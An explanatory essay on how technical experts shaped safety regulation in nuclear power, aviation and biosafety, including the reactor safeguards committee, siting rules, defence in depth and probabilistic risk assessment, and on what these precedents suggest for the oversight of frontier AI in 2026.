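# Nuclear, aerospace and biosecurity experts in safety regulation and in AI policy

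## Three hazardous technologies and the experts who helped regulate them

One failure in nuclear power, civil aviation or research on dangerous pathogens can kill many people or do lasting damage. Engineers and scientists who worked in these fields helped design their safety rules. They sat on advisory committees, calculated the odds of accidents, approved aircraft designs, investigated crashes and inspected one another's plants, and some biologists wrote rules for their own laboratories. Governments and companies now face a comparable job with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and some of the people doing it look to the older industries for methods. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, reasoning that a young field need not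 reinvent risk management.

But the older industries did not start out with good regulators. Congress eventually abolished the agency that regulated American nuclear power for its first two decades.

### The regulators

Nuclear regulation in the United States grew out of weapons production. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, after almost a year of argument over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was a civilian body, but its main work was producing nuclear weapons, and the government kept a monopoly on fissionable material. Congress opened the way to commercial nuclear power only in 1954. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes three major functions that the AEC had by law: developing and testing nuclear weapons, encouraging private industry to expand the peaceful uses of atomic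 energy, and regulating the safety of those uses.

The second and third of these duties conflicted. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back a new industry's growth. During the 1960s a growing number of critics thought it was too lenient on radiation limits, reactor safety, the siting of plants and environmental protection. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not do both jobs.

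President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of the AEC's two successors to 19 January 1975. One was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent body of five commissioners that regulates only civilian nuclear activities. The other took over weapons, research and the promotion of nuclear power, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The split removed a conflict of interest but did not by itself make reactors safe. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened four years later.

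Aviation has two federal safety bodies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Congress set up in 1958 as the Federal Aviation Agency, writes safety rules, certifies aircraft designs, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations. It cannot write rules or fine airlines, and the FAA may reject its recommendations. The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA. Investigators sometimes have to find fault with the FAA, which is awkward when both agencies answer to the same cabinet secretary. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975, within months of the AEC's break-up. The FAA had a duty to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it until 1996, when Congress rewrote its mandate to put safety first.

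Biology has no equivalent of the NRC, and its closest thing to a general rule-setter is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different sources. Institutions that take NIH money for such work must follow the guidelines and run a committee to review proposed experiments. The penalty for breaking the guidelines is the loss of funding, so a company that takes no federal money doesn't have to follow them unless another rule requires it. Separate laws cover a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The NIH also pays for much of the research whose hazards it judges, which makes it somewhat like the old AEC.

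Experts in these three fields could therefore have very different powers, depending on where they worked. An NRC engineer who finds a flaw can hold up a licence, whereas an NTSB engineer can only publish the finding and press for a change.

### Technical experts and their six roles

A technical expert, for the purpose of this history, is someone whose authority comes from working knowledge of the technology and of the ways it fails: a reactor physicist, a metallurgist, a flight-test engineer, a microbiologist, the biosafety officer of a laboratory. Such people rarely had the last word. Of the five commissioners whom Truman chose for the first AEC, only Robert Bacher, a physicist who had spent the war at Los Alamos, was a scientist. The others included a newspaper editor, a businessman and the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The scientists and engineers did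 most of their work below or beside the people who decided, in six roles:

- Standing advisers sit on a permanent committee of outside scientists that reviews a regulator's decisions, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards does for the NRC.
- Risk analysts calculate how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be, starting from the failure rates of parts and people. Engineers call the method probabilistic risk assessment.
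- Certifiers check that a design meets the rules before it enters service. In American aviation many of them are employees of the manufacturer who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, a practice known as delegation.
- Investigators work out why an accident happened and what would prevent the next one. Some also study near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not.
- Peer inspectors come from an industry body and from other operators, and evaluate a plant much as a visiting colleague would.
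- Authors of voluntary rules set limits on their own work before a government does, as molecular biologists did at the Asilomar conference in California in 1975.

Some of these roles tie experts much more closely than others to the companies they judge. A certifier employed by the manufacturer knows the aircraft well but works for a company with a delivery schedule to meet. An outside adviser has no such employer, but may see the design only a few days a month and depend on what the company chooses to show. All three industries face this tradeoff between knowledge and independence, because the people who best understand a new technology mostly work for whoever is building it. A regulator that relies on them too heavily risks regulatory capture, in which it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

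Experts in a regulatory role also spend a good part of their time choosing numbers or margins that the evidence does not dictate. In the 1960s and 1970s, nobody could settle how much harm low doses of radiation do. The AEC and later the NRC still had to set a limit, so they combined the available science with the judgement of leading authorities, and people argued over the result for decades.

Experts on the same technology can have different kinds of expertise. Nuclear safety engineers study how a valve, a pump or a tired operator might fail by accident. Arms-control specialists study how a government might deliberately build or use a weapon, and how its rivals could check a promise not to. Both are "nuclear experts", yet an arms-control specialist may never have read a reactor licence application. Policy specialists, such as lawyers and economists, know how rules get made and enforced but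 usually depend on others for the engineering. Biology has a similar division: biosafety prevents accidental exposure to pathogens or their accidental release, while biosecurity prevents their theft or deliberate misuse. Some people have done both kinds of work. But even if many nuclear and biological experts work in AI policy, one can't tell how much safety engineering experience they bring without knowing what each of them used to do.

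### Defence in depth

Defence in depth, an idea from reactor engineering, appears in almost every comparison with other technologies. It means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure causes a disaster.

In the most common type of reactor, the uranium fuel sits inside long metal tubes called cladding, which hold in the radioactive products of fission. The tubes stand inside a thick steel pressure vessel, and the vessel and its pipes hold the cooling water. The containment, usually a building of reinforced concrete with a steel lining, surrounds the vessel. A large release of radioactivity normally requires all three barriers to fail. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, which destroyed much of the cladding, but the accident ended without a major release.

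The idea is appealing because three mediocre barriers can together make a very reliable system. Suppose each barrier fails in one accident out of 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

The weak point is the word "independent". Let *c* be the chance that a single cause, such as a flood or a loss of electrical power, defeats every barrier at once, and let *p* be the chance that each barrier fails separately. The chance of losing all three is then

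*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*³.

With *p* at one in 100 and *c* at one in 1,000, the risk is almost exactly one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than in the first calculation. Making the cladding ten times more reliable would hardly help, because it would shrink only the second term, from about one in a million to one in ten million. The first term, which is nearly all of the risk, would not change.

This is roughly what happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators and switchgear. Without power, the operators could not keep three reactors cool. The fuel overheated, and its cladding reacted with steam to produce hydrogen. Molten fuel then broke through the pressure vessels, and the containments leaked. The barriers were physically separate, but they all depended on cooling that required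 electricity.

A shared cause of failure can be much smaller than a tsunami. In March 1975, two months after the NRC opened, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire by using a lit candle to look for air leaks, as the NRC recounts. The flames spread along electrical cables and knocked out the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. Operators kept the core covered with other pumps, and no barrier broke. The backup systems had looked like several layers on a diagram of the plant, but their cables ran so close together that they were closer to a single layer.

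### Oversight of frontier AI in December 2026

No US agency licenses frontier AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. The first line of control is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. Each company sets its own danger levels, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. Özcan contrasts this with older industries, where a government agency commonly defines the acceptable level of risk, the developer has to show that its product meets it, and inspectors come back to check. She finds that AI frameworks loosely define both the conditions for a response and the response itself, that the response may not follow even when the conditions are met, and that no outside check is both mandatory and continuous.

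That description fits the US federal government better than the EU or California. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that do not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Both laws make part of a voluntary practice mandatory. Neither requires developers to obtain a government licence before releasing a model, and developers still have much of the say in how much risk is acceptable. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026.

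The main civilian testing body in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center has since changed its name to the one on its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most of its published work still carries the name CAISI.

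CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, concentrating on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed. This is like examining reactor fuel without its cladding. Whether the safeguards work is a separate question.

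The centre's official duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing US dominance of international standards. The AEC had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. CAISI writes no binding rules, so its conflict cannot weaken a licence condition, but it could affect what the centre tests and publishes.

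Its position is weak in other ways. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, and two former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will influence its findings; others think that closeness to the president could bring money and attention. The centre had not stopped publishing entirely by December, although the same story says that it no longer publishes its research. NIST's list of its publications includes a draft guide, open for public comment until February 2027, to measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model's help than without it.

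The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and studies safeguards, sometimes jointly with CAISI. Like CAISI, it works by agreement with developers and cannot license models.

A second American effort involves the national security agencies. In June 2026 Trump ordered a classified assessment of the hacking abilities of advanced models. Participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. In August, a White House official told Reuters that the tests were ready but did not immediately say how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration later refused to give key documents on the testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's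 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, act as independent assessors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also both writes and applies rules, but its rules are public, so an engineer who has never worked for the government can read one and say that it is wrong.

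## Standing committees of independent scientists

In June 1947 the AEC appointed a group of outside scientists, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, to look for faults in its reactors. The physicist Edward Teller chaired it for six years. The government then owned every reactor in the country, so the committee was checking the work of the agency that had appointed it. According to Mazuzan and Walker, Teller recalled that the members were about as popular as a traffic cop, and friends who wanted faster progress called them the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

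Other industries had learned about safety by trial and error. Teller thought reactors were too dangerous for that, because one large release of radioactive material could endanger a whole city. The committee instead asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and add equipment to prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and judged the analysis inadequate if they found a plausible accident the designer had missed. An engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should rest on experience, and he resigned after the first meeting. His objection was reasonable, but there was hardly any experience with reactors to draw on.

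By 1951 the AEC had turned this procedure into a required document, the hazards summary report. In it, a designer had to list the reactor's known hazards, describe the weather, water and earthquake risk at the site, and estimate how much radioactive material would escape if something failed. In 1953 the AEC merged the committee with another that dealt with reactor locations to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS).

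Its members did not believe in perfect safety. "Any system can be defeated by a great enough fool," wrote McCullough, Mills and Teller in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*. They thought that reactor workers, like workers in other industries, knowingly accepted some danger, but that there was a moral obligation to protect the neighbours, who had made no such choice. They calculated that a reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat would still hold as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium a day after shutdown. The simplest way to protect the neighbours was to build reactors far from where people lived.

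### Distance and containment

By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for the exclusion area, the land around a reactor on which nobody could live:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

Here *R* is the radius in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The members assumed that half of the fission products, the radioactive material left when uranium atoms split, would escape in a cloud. After allowing for weather and evacuation time, they set the boundary where a person would receive 300 roentgens of radiation, enough to make almost anyone ill and kill some people. They were very cautious in assuming such a large release, but they accepted a rather high dose at the boundary.

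A research reactor of 1,000 kilowatts needs a radius of 0.01 × 31.6, or about 0.3 mile, which would fit on a large campus. For a modern power reactor of 3,000,000 kilowatts, the radius is 0.01 × 1,732, or about 17 miles. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the land required rises in proportion to power. The power reactor would need about 940 square miles, roughly nine-tenths of the land area of Rhode Island. No utility could afford that much land, and utilities also wanted plants near their customers to save on transmission lines.

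Engineers found that they could build reactors closer to cities by enclosing them. At West Milton, New York, within 30 miles of Albany, General Electric's designers put a submarine reactor inside a large steel shell. Almost all American power reactors designed afterward had containment structures. Mazuzan and Walker give the heat output and exclusion distance of three early plants, which show how much land the shells saved.

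| Plant | Heat output (kW) | Radius under the 1948 rule (miles) | Actual exclusion distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, Illinois | 630,000 | 7.9 | 0.5 |
| Indian Point, New York | 585,000 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Elk River, Minnesota | 58,000 | 2.4 | 0.23 |

The assumptions that regulators used by 1960 explain the difference. They assumed that a severe accident would release about 16% of the reactor's fission products into the containment building, and that 0.1% of this material would leak out each day. On the first day, the public would be exposed to 0.016% of the reactor's fission products (0.16 × 0.001). The 1948 rule had assumed 50%, about 3,000 times as much. This reduction depends entirely on the building staying intact.

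### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a company led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor named after Enrico Fermi at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, 29 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and can make at least as much fuel as it uses. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. Much of what anyone knew about such reactors came from a small experimental breeder in Idaho, whose core had partly melted during a test two months before the application.

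The ACRS wrote to the AEC on 6 June that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to assure the public's safety at that site. It asked for more experiments and faster work on a larger test breeder. The members disagreed about how far research could settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who had led the detailed review, told AEC staff that confidence on this point ranged from about 95% to as low as 50%. In a later letter he argued for a prototype, writing that new technologies always brought surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety.

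The AEC treated the ACRS's letter as an internal paper. On 28 June its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the plant's groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to permit construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the ACRS's conclusions into the record. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for the full letter. The AEC sent it with a request for confidentiality, and the Joint Committee returned it. Michigan's governor also asked for the letter, and the AEC refused.

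On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, to let construction begin. The permit was conditional. The company would need a separate licence to operate the plant and would have to resolve the safety questions first. It had also agreed to carry out many of the tests that the ACRS wanted. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, told his colleagues that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice. So the AEC had not clearly overruled its scientists, but outsiders could not judge that while the letter was secret. A conditional permit also makes it much harder for a regulator to refuse an operating licence later, because the company will already have spent millions on the plant.

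Senator Clinton Anderson, who had chaired the Joint Committee during the dispute, wanted to make such decisions public. He got his chance in 1957 because the nuclear industry badly needed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would cover accident claims beyond what private insurers could pay. Anderson had provisions added to the bill that made the ACRS a statutory body, so the AEC could no longer abolish it, and required it to review every application for a power or test reactor and publish its reports. AEC officials feared that members would be less frank in public and that good people might refuse to serve, but they accepted the changes to get the insurance.

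Congressman Chet Holifield wanted to go further and bar the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) from licensing any reactor on which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reported adversely. The House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment, so the ACRS could embarrass the AEC but could not stop it from licensing a reactor.

The Fermi plant had an accident in October 1966, when a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and two of the 103 fuel assemblies melted. No radiation escaped, and the accident did not seriously test the plant's layers of protection, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a nonprofit that favours new nuclear plants. The accident therefore doesn't settle whether the site was too close to Detroit, but it does support Brooks on surprises, since the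 cause was as trivial as a loose plate.

### Numbers in the siting rules

For its first years as a statutory body, the ACRS judged each site separately. For the Elk River site in Minnesota, the company calculated that in an accident, a person who stayed at the plant boundary for eight hours would receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid gland. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm, and the AEC later set a limit of 300 for the thyroid. The committee thought 4,800 far too high to accept as a standard, but it approved the site in 1958 on condition that the containment met its specified leak rate and the plant acquired more land around it. The commissioners then asked whether the committee was applying the same standard everywhere.

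Clifford Beck, who ran the AEC's hazard evaluation branch, wanted written criteria. Industry objected to his first draft in 1959, partly because the public might come to see the suggested distances as fixed. Pressure for guidance grew after officials in Jamestown, New York, lost a proposed reactor and complained that the AEC was applying requirements that had not existed when they first discussed the plan.

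Beck's most stubborn opponents were the scientists on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). In *Reactor Site Criteria*, a letter to the AEC chairman dated 22 October 1960, they advised against putting numerical criteria in federal regulations. They argued that nobody could yet prove the right numbers by experiment, so official ones would create "a false sense of positiveness". Fixed numbers might also discourage applicants from working out better ones, and a company that had met them might stop watching for problems nobody had foreseen.

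The committee did use numbers in its own reviews. It applied a limit of about 25 roentgens for a member of the public, which it called arbitrary, and it described the reasoning behind its assumed accident as "admittedly loose". Its members thought such figures useful as an aid to judgement but dangerous as law. When a commissioner asked for something that the public could use, the committee's chairman replied in December with general principles, giving numbers only as examples. In *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors*, Silverman (1960) wrote that a plant should normally have at least three independent physical barriers and that even the worst possible accident should not kill a catastrophic number of people.

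Beck accepted that his figures were partly arbitrary, but he thought published figures were better than an unwritten practice. He expected companies to do more research to "beat the system" by showing that their own reactors justified less strict figures. The two sides eventually agreed to call the criteria a guide. The AEC published them on 1 June 1962 and moved the sample calculations to a separate technical paper.

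The guide defined distances by dose:

- At the edge of the exclusion area, a person must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, in the first two hours of a severe accident.
- Around this lies a low population zone, at whose outer edge the same limits apply for the whole accident.
- The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far away as the edge of that zone.

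When applied to existing plants, the guide produced distances close to those they already had. The AEC called it an interim measure. Sixty years later the NRC's rules for new reactors still included a limit of 25 rem in two hours, so the committee was right that official numbers are hard to change. Beck was also right that without numbers, an applicant could not tell in advance what the regulator would accept, and a critic could not show that it had accepted too much. Companies that write frontier safety frameworks face the same choice about whether to set numbers, and Özcan's complaint that they define their conditions loosely is close to Beck's.

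### Pressure vessels and molten cores

By the mid-1960s utilities were ordering much larger reactors. The second unit at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, would produce nearly five times as much heat as the first. The siting guide assumed that the containment would survive any credible accident, but some ACRS members began to doubt that assumption.

One worry was that the steel pressure vessel might burst. Fragments might then pierce the containment, and emergency pumps might be unable to keep water on the core. In November 1965 the committee wrote to the AEC that such a rupture was very unlikely but deserved more attention as reactors grew and moved closer to cities. It asked for better design, manufacture and inspection, and for ways to limit the damage if a vessel failed. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose code governs pressure vessels, added rules in 1970 for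 inspecting nuclear components throughout their working lives. The AEC relied on making a burst extremely unlikely and did not make protection against one a general requirement.

The other worry came up in 1966, when the committee was reviewing the second Indian Point unit and the third at Dresden. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because its fission products keep decaying. At first this heat is about 6% or 7% of full power, or some 200,000 kilowatts in a 3,000,000-kilowatt reactor. If cooling failed, the core could melt through the vessel and then break the containment, either by burning through the floor or by raising the pressure inside. A small reactor might lose heat through the walls quickly enough to avoid this, but a large one might not. The containment of a large reactor therefore depended on the same cooling as the barriers inside it, a weakness that the Fukushima accident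 later exposed.

The committee pressed for stronger emergency cooling at both plants. It also drafted a general letter on core melting but held it back when the AEC agreed to appoint a task force. William Ergen, a former ACRS member at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the task force, which reported in October 1967. The group considered a meltdown improbable but accepted that one could breach the containment.

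The AEC chose to concentrate on preventing the core from melting rather than require buildings that could hold a molten core. It required better emergency cooling systems, issued interim criteria for their performance in 1971 and adopted stricter ones in 1973 after long public hearings. This made reactors safer but left the public more dependent on the cooling system. The committee had found the problem during ordinary reviews of water-cooled reactors, before an accident exposed it. Later critics would call this kind of review unnecessary.

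### Why its advice counted

Distinguished experts can give careful advice and still have no effect when governments do not need their approval to act. In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how to control atomic energy internationally. David Lilienthal, later the first AEC chairman, led them, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied many of the ideas. Their Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspectors alone could not stop a country from diverting a civilian programme to weapons, so an international authority should own the uranium mines and run the plants that could make bomb material. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, the United States would not give up its bombs first, and governments never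 adopted it.

After 1957, the AEC could not lawfully license a power reactor until the ACRS had reviewed the application, so it could not avoid the committee in a difficult case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985) fills six volumes with more than 1,000 reports from 1957 to 1984. In the foreword, the committee's chairman, David Ward, describes most of them as mundane and concedes that a few may have been unwise. Under mandatory review, experts spend much of their time on cases where they have little to add, because nobody knows beforehand which case will produce the next core-melting problem.

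Publishing the committee's advice mattered at least as much. In 1956 the ACRS was already reviewing reactors and had plainly warned the AEC about the Fermi plant, but the AEC could keep the warning private until Murray revealed it. After 1957 the commissioners could still reject the committee's advice, but Congress, the press and a plant's opponents could see them do it. From 1973 the committee also met in public. AEC officials may have been right that open meetings would make some members more guarded. The withheld letter of 1966 shows that important advice could go unpublished even after 1957.

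The case for giving such a committee its own staff is more practical. ACRS members serve part-time. In the mid-1950s AEC employees handled the committee's administrative work, and both the committee and those employees depended heavily on data from the licence applicant. The committee now has an executive director and a technical support branch, which plans its reviews and prepares members for technical discussions, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Staff can help part-time members find the weak point in a very long application. They can't replace experiments, which the ACRS had to ask the AEC or the applicant to do.

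### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He accused the commission of throttling nuclear power and told it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. One reason he gave for wanting more nuclear energy was AI's demand for electricity. He also ordered the staff and functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cut to the legal minimum, and told the committee to concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues.

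A president cannot repeal the 1957 law by executive order, so the ACRS must still report on new reactors and proposed safety standards. But it can review less of each application. In October 2026, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff finished reviewing a plan for four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas. The ACRS had examined only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics", according to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026).

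The NRC is changing its own rules at the same time. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting, which Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) said might be the most consequential in a generation. In November it announced a separate rule to narrow the ACRS's reviews, which the chairmen of both the NRC and the ACRS, the latter Greg Halnon, supported in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule ends mandatory committee review for 85 licence renewals, according to an investment newsletter, Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026). The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, a form that agencies use when they expect no serious objection and normally withdraw if they receive one. The public can comment until 17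 December.

The Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, a bill in Congress, would let the NRC decide which licence applications the committee reviews. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Harshbarger, argues that Congress created the committee when regulators had few experts of their own. It says that the NRC now has plenty, and that routine reviews take the committee's time away from unfamiliar designs.

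There is some evidence for this. Longstreth and colleagues report that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes advanced reactors, interviewed regulators and current and former ACRS members. The Alliance concluded that the committee's reviews of water-cooled reactors were too long and generally not useful, while its reviews of new designs were valuable. Longstreth and colleagues would also take the committee off routine work, but they warn that too much change at the NRC at once could slow it down and damage public confidence in nuclear safety.

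House Democrats objected to the bill in July because it would limit independent reviews of new reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). They have a good argument from history, because Indian Point and Dresden were water-cooled reactors, the type that regulators understood best, and a review confined to novel designs might have missed them. Supporters could correctly answer that reactors of that size were novel in 1966, but somebody would have had to recognise that at the time. Under the bill, the NRC would decide whether a design was novel, although the committee could recommend issues for further review. In 1956 the equivalent decision would have fallen to the commissioners, including Strauss, who was already planning to attend the groundbreaking.

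## Calculating the probability of an accident

In 1960 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had warned against official numbers that nobody could check by experiment. Some engineers thought they could calculate such numbers instead. No large power reactor meltdowns were on record, but industry had plenty of data on pumps that would not start and valves that stuck. If a disaster was a chain of such small failures, engineers might be able to calculate its probability from the probabilities of the individual failures.

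Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) grew out of this idea. An analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

### Two parachutes

Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, illustrates the method with a parachute jump. The numbers below are made up.

The analyst starts with an initiating event, which puts someone in danger unless other equipment works. Here, that event is the jump. In a reactor, it might be a broken pipe or the loss of outside power.

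An event tree then shows what can happen next, with a branch wherever a safety system can work or fail. The jumper lands safely if the main parachute opens, or if it fails and the reserve opens. Only the path where both fail ends in death.

The analyst finds the chance that the reserve fails by drawing a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. The reserve fails if it tangles or never deploys. It never deploys only if the ripcord breaks and an automatic opening device also fails, and that device fails if its altimeter malfunctions or its battery is dead. The analyst adds the chances of causes joined by "or", which is accurate enough if the chances are small, and multiplies the chances of causes joined by "and".

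- The device fails: 0.01 (altimeter) + 0.03 (battery) = 0.04
- The reserve never deploys: 0.005 (ripcord) × 0.04 = 0.0002
- The reserve fails: 0.0002 + 0.0008 (tangling) = 0.001

If the main parachute also fails once in 1,000 jumps, both fail in one jump in a million (0.001 × 0.001). Multiplying this probability by the number of jumps gives a frequency. A club that makes 20,000 jumps a year should expect 0.02 deaths a year, or one every 50 years. The club can also use the calculation to decide where to spend its money. A battery that never died would prevent only 15% of reserve failures, because most come from tangling.

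But, as with a reactor's barriers, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the two parachutes fail independently. Suppose that one in 20 failures of the main parachute comes from a mistake, such as bad packing, that also ruins the reserve. Such mistakes then make both parachutes fail in 0.001 × 0.05 of jumps, or 50 in a million. The club should expect about one death a year, even though each parachute is as reliable as before.

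A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail for the same reason. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of two pumps that both fail because someone maintained them incorrectly. Such failures are hard to include in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) because the analyst must first think of the shared cause, and records of two pumps failing together for the same reason are much scarcer than records of one pump failing.

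A reactor PRA has thousands of paths instead of three. The analyst adds up the frequencies of every path that ends in a damaged core. A typical total, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, is 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one accident in about 26,000 years of running one reactor.

### Guesses before 1972

One of the first attempts began in 1953, when a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, proposed calculating the chance of a disaster from the small malfunctions that would lead to it. Within eight months, the company found that it could not get realistic answers. According to Bartel, neither its statisticians nor its engineers knew both statistics and reactors.

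In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published WASH-740, a study of the worst accident its experts could imagine at a power reactor. WASH-740 estimated that such an accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The AEC could estimate the probability only by polling experts, some of whom refused to give a number. A 1965 update, which considered larger reactors, put the worst case at perhaps 45,000 deaths. A contractor tried to put this figure in context by estimating how likely an accident was. One of its methods could show only that the rate was no higher than one accident every 500 reactor-years. Another put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. The AEC's staff thought the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

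Nuclear experts disagreed widely about the reliability of emergency shutdown systems. When something goes wrong in a reactor, control rods should enter the core and stop the chain reaction. Wellock reports that General Electric put the odds of an accident in which the rods failed to do so at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought that the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. The company could probably have reached so low a figure only by treating the failures of many parts as independent, but a shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

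### The Reactor Safety Study

Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised him a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to direct it. Some officials mainly wanted better publicity, and the AEC's general manager hoped to "bury WASH-740". Stephen Hanauer, the technical adviser who had recruited Rasmussen, worried that the study might have the opposite effect, and wrote, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

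The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Saul Levine of the AEC managed it day to day. The team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It used event trees to define thousands of possible accidents, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail, based on data about pumps, pipes, valves and human error. It then estimated how many people would die, using 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census figures.

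The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC by then, published the results. People usually call the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) by its report number, WASH-1400. It gave these odds:

| Accident | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core melts | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3,000,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
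| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

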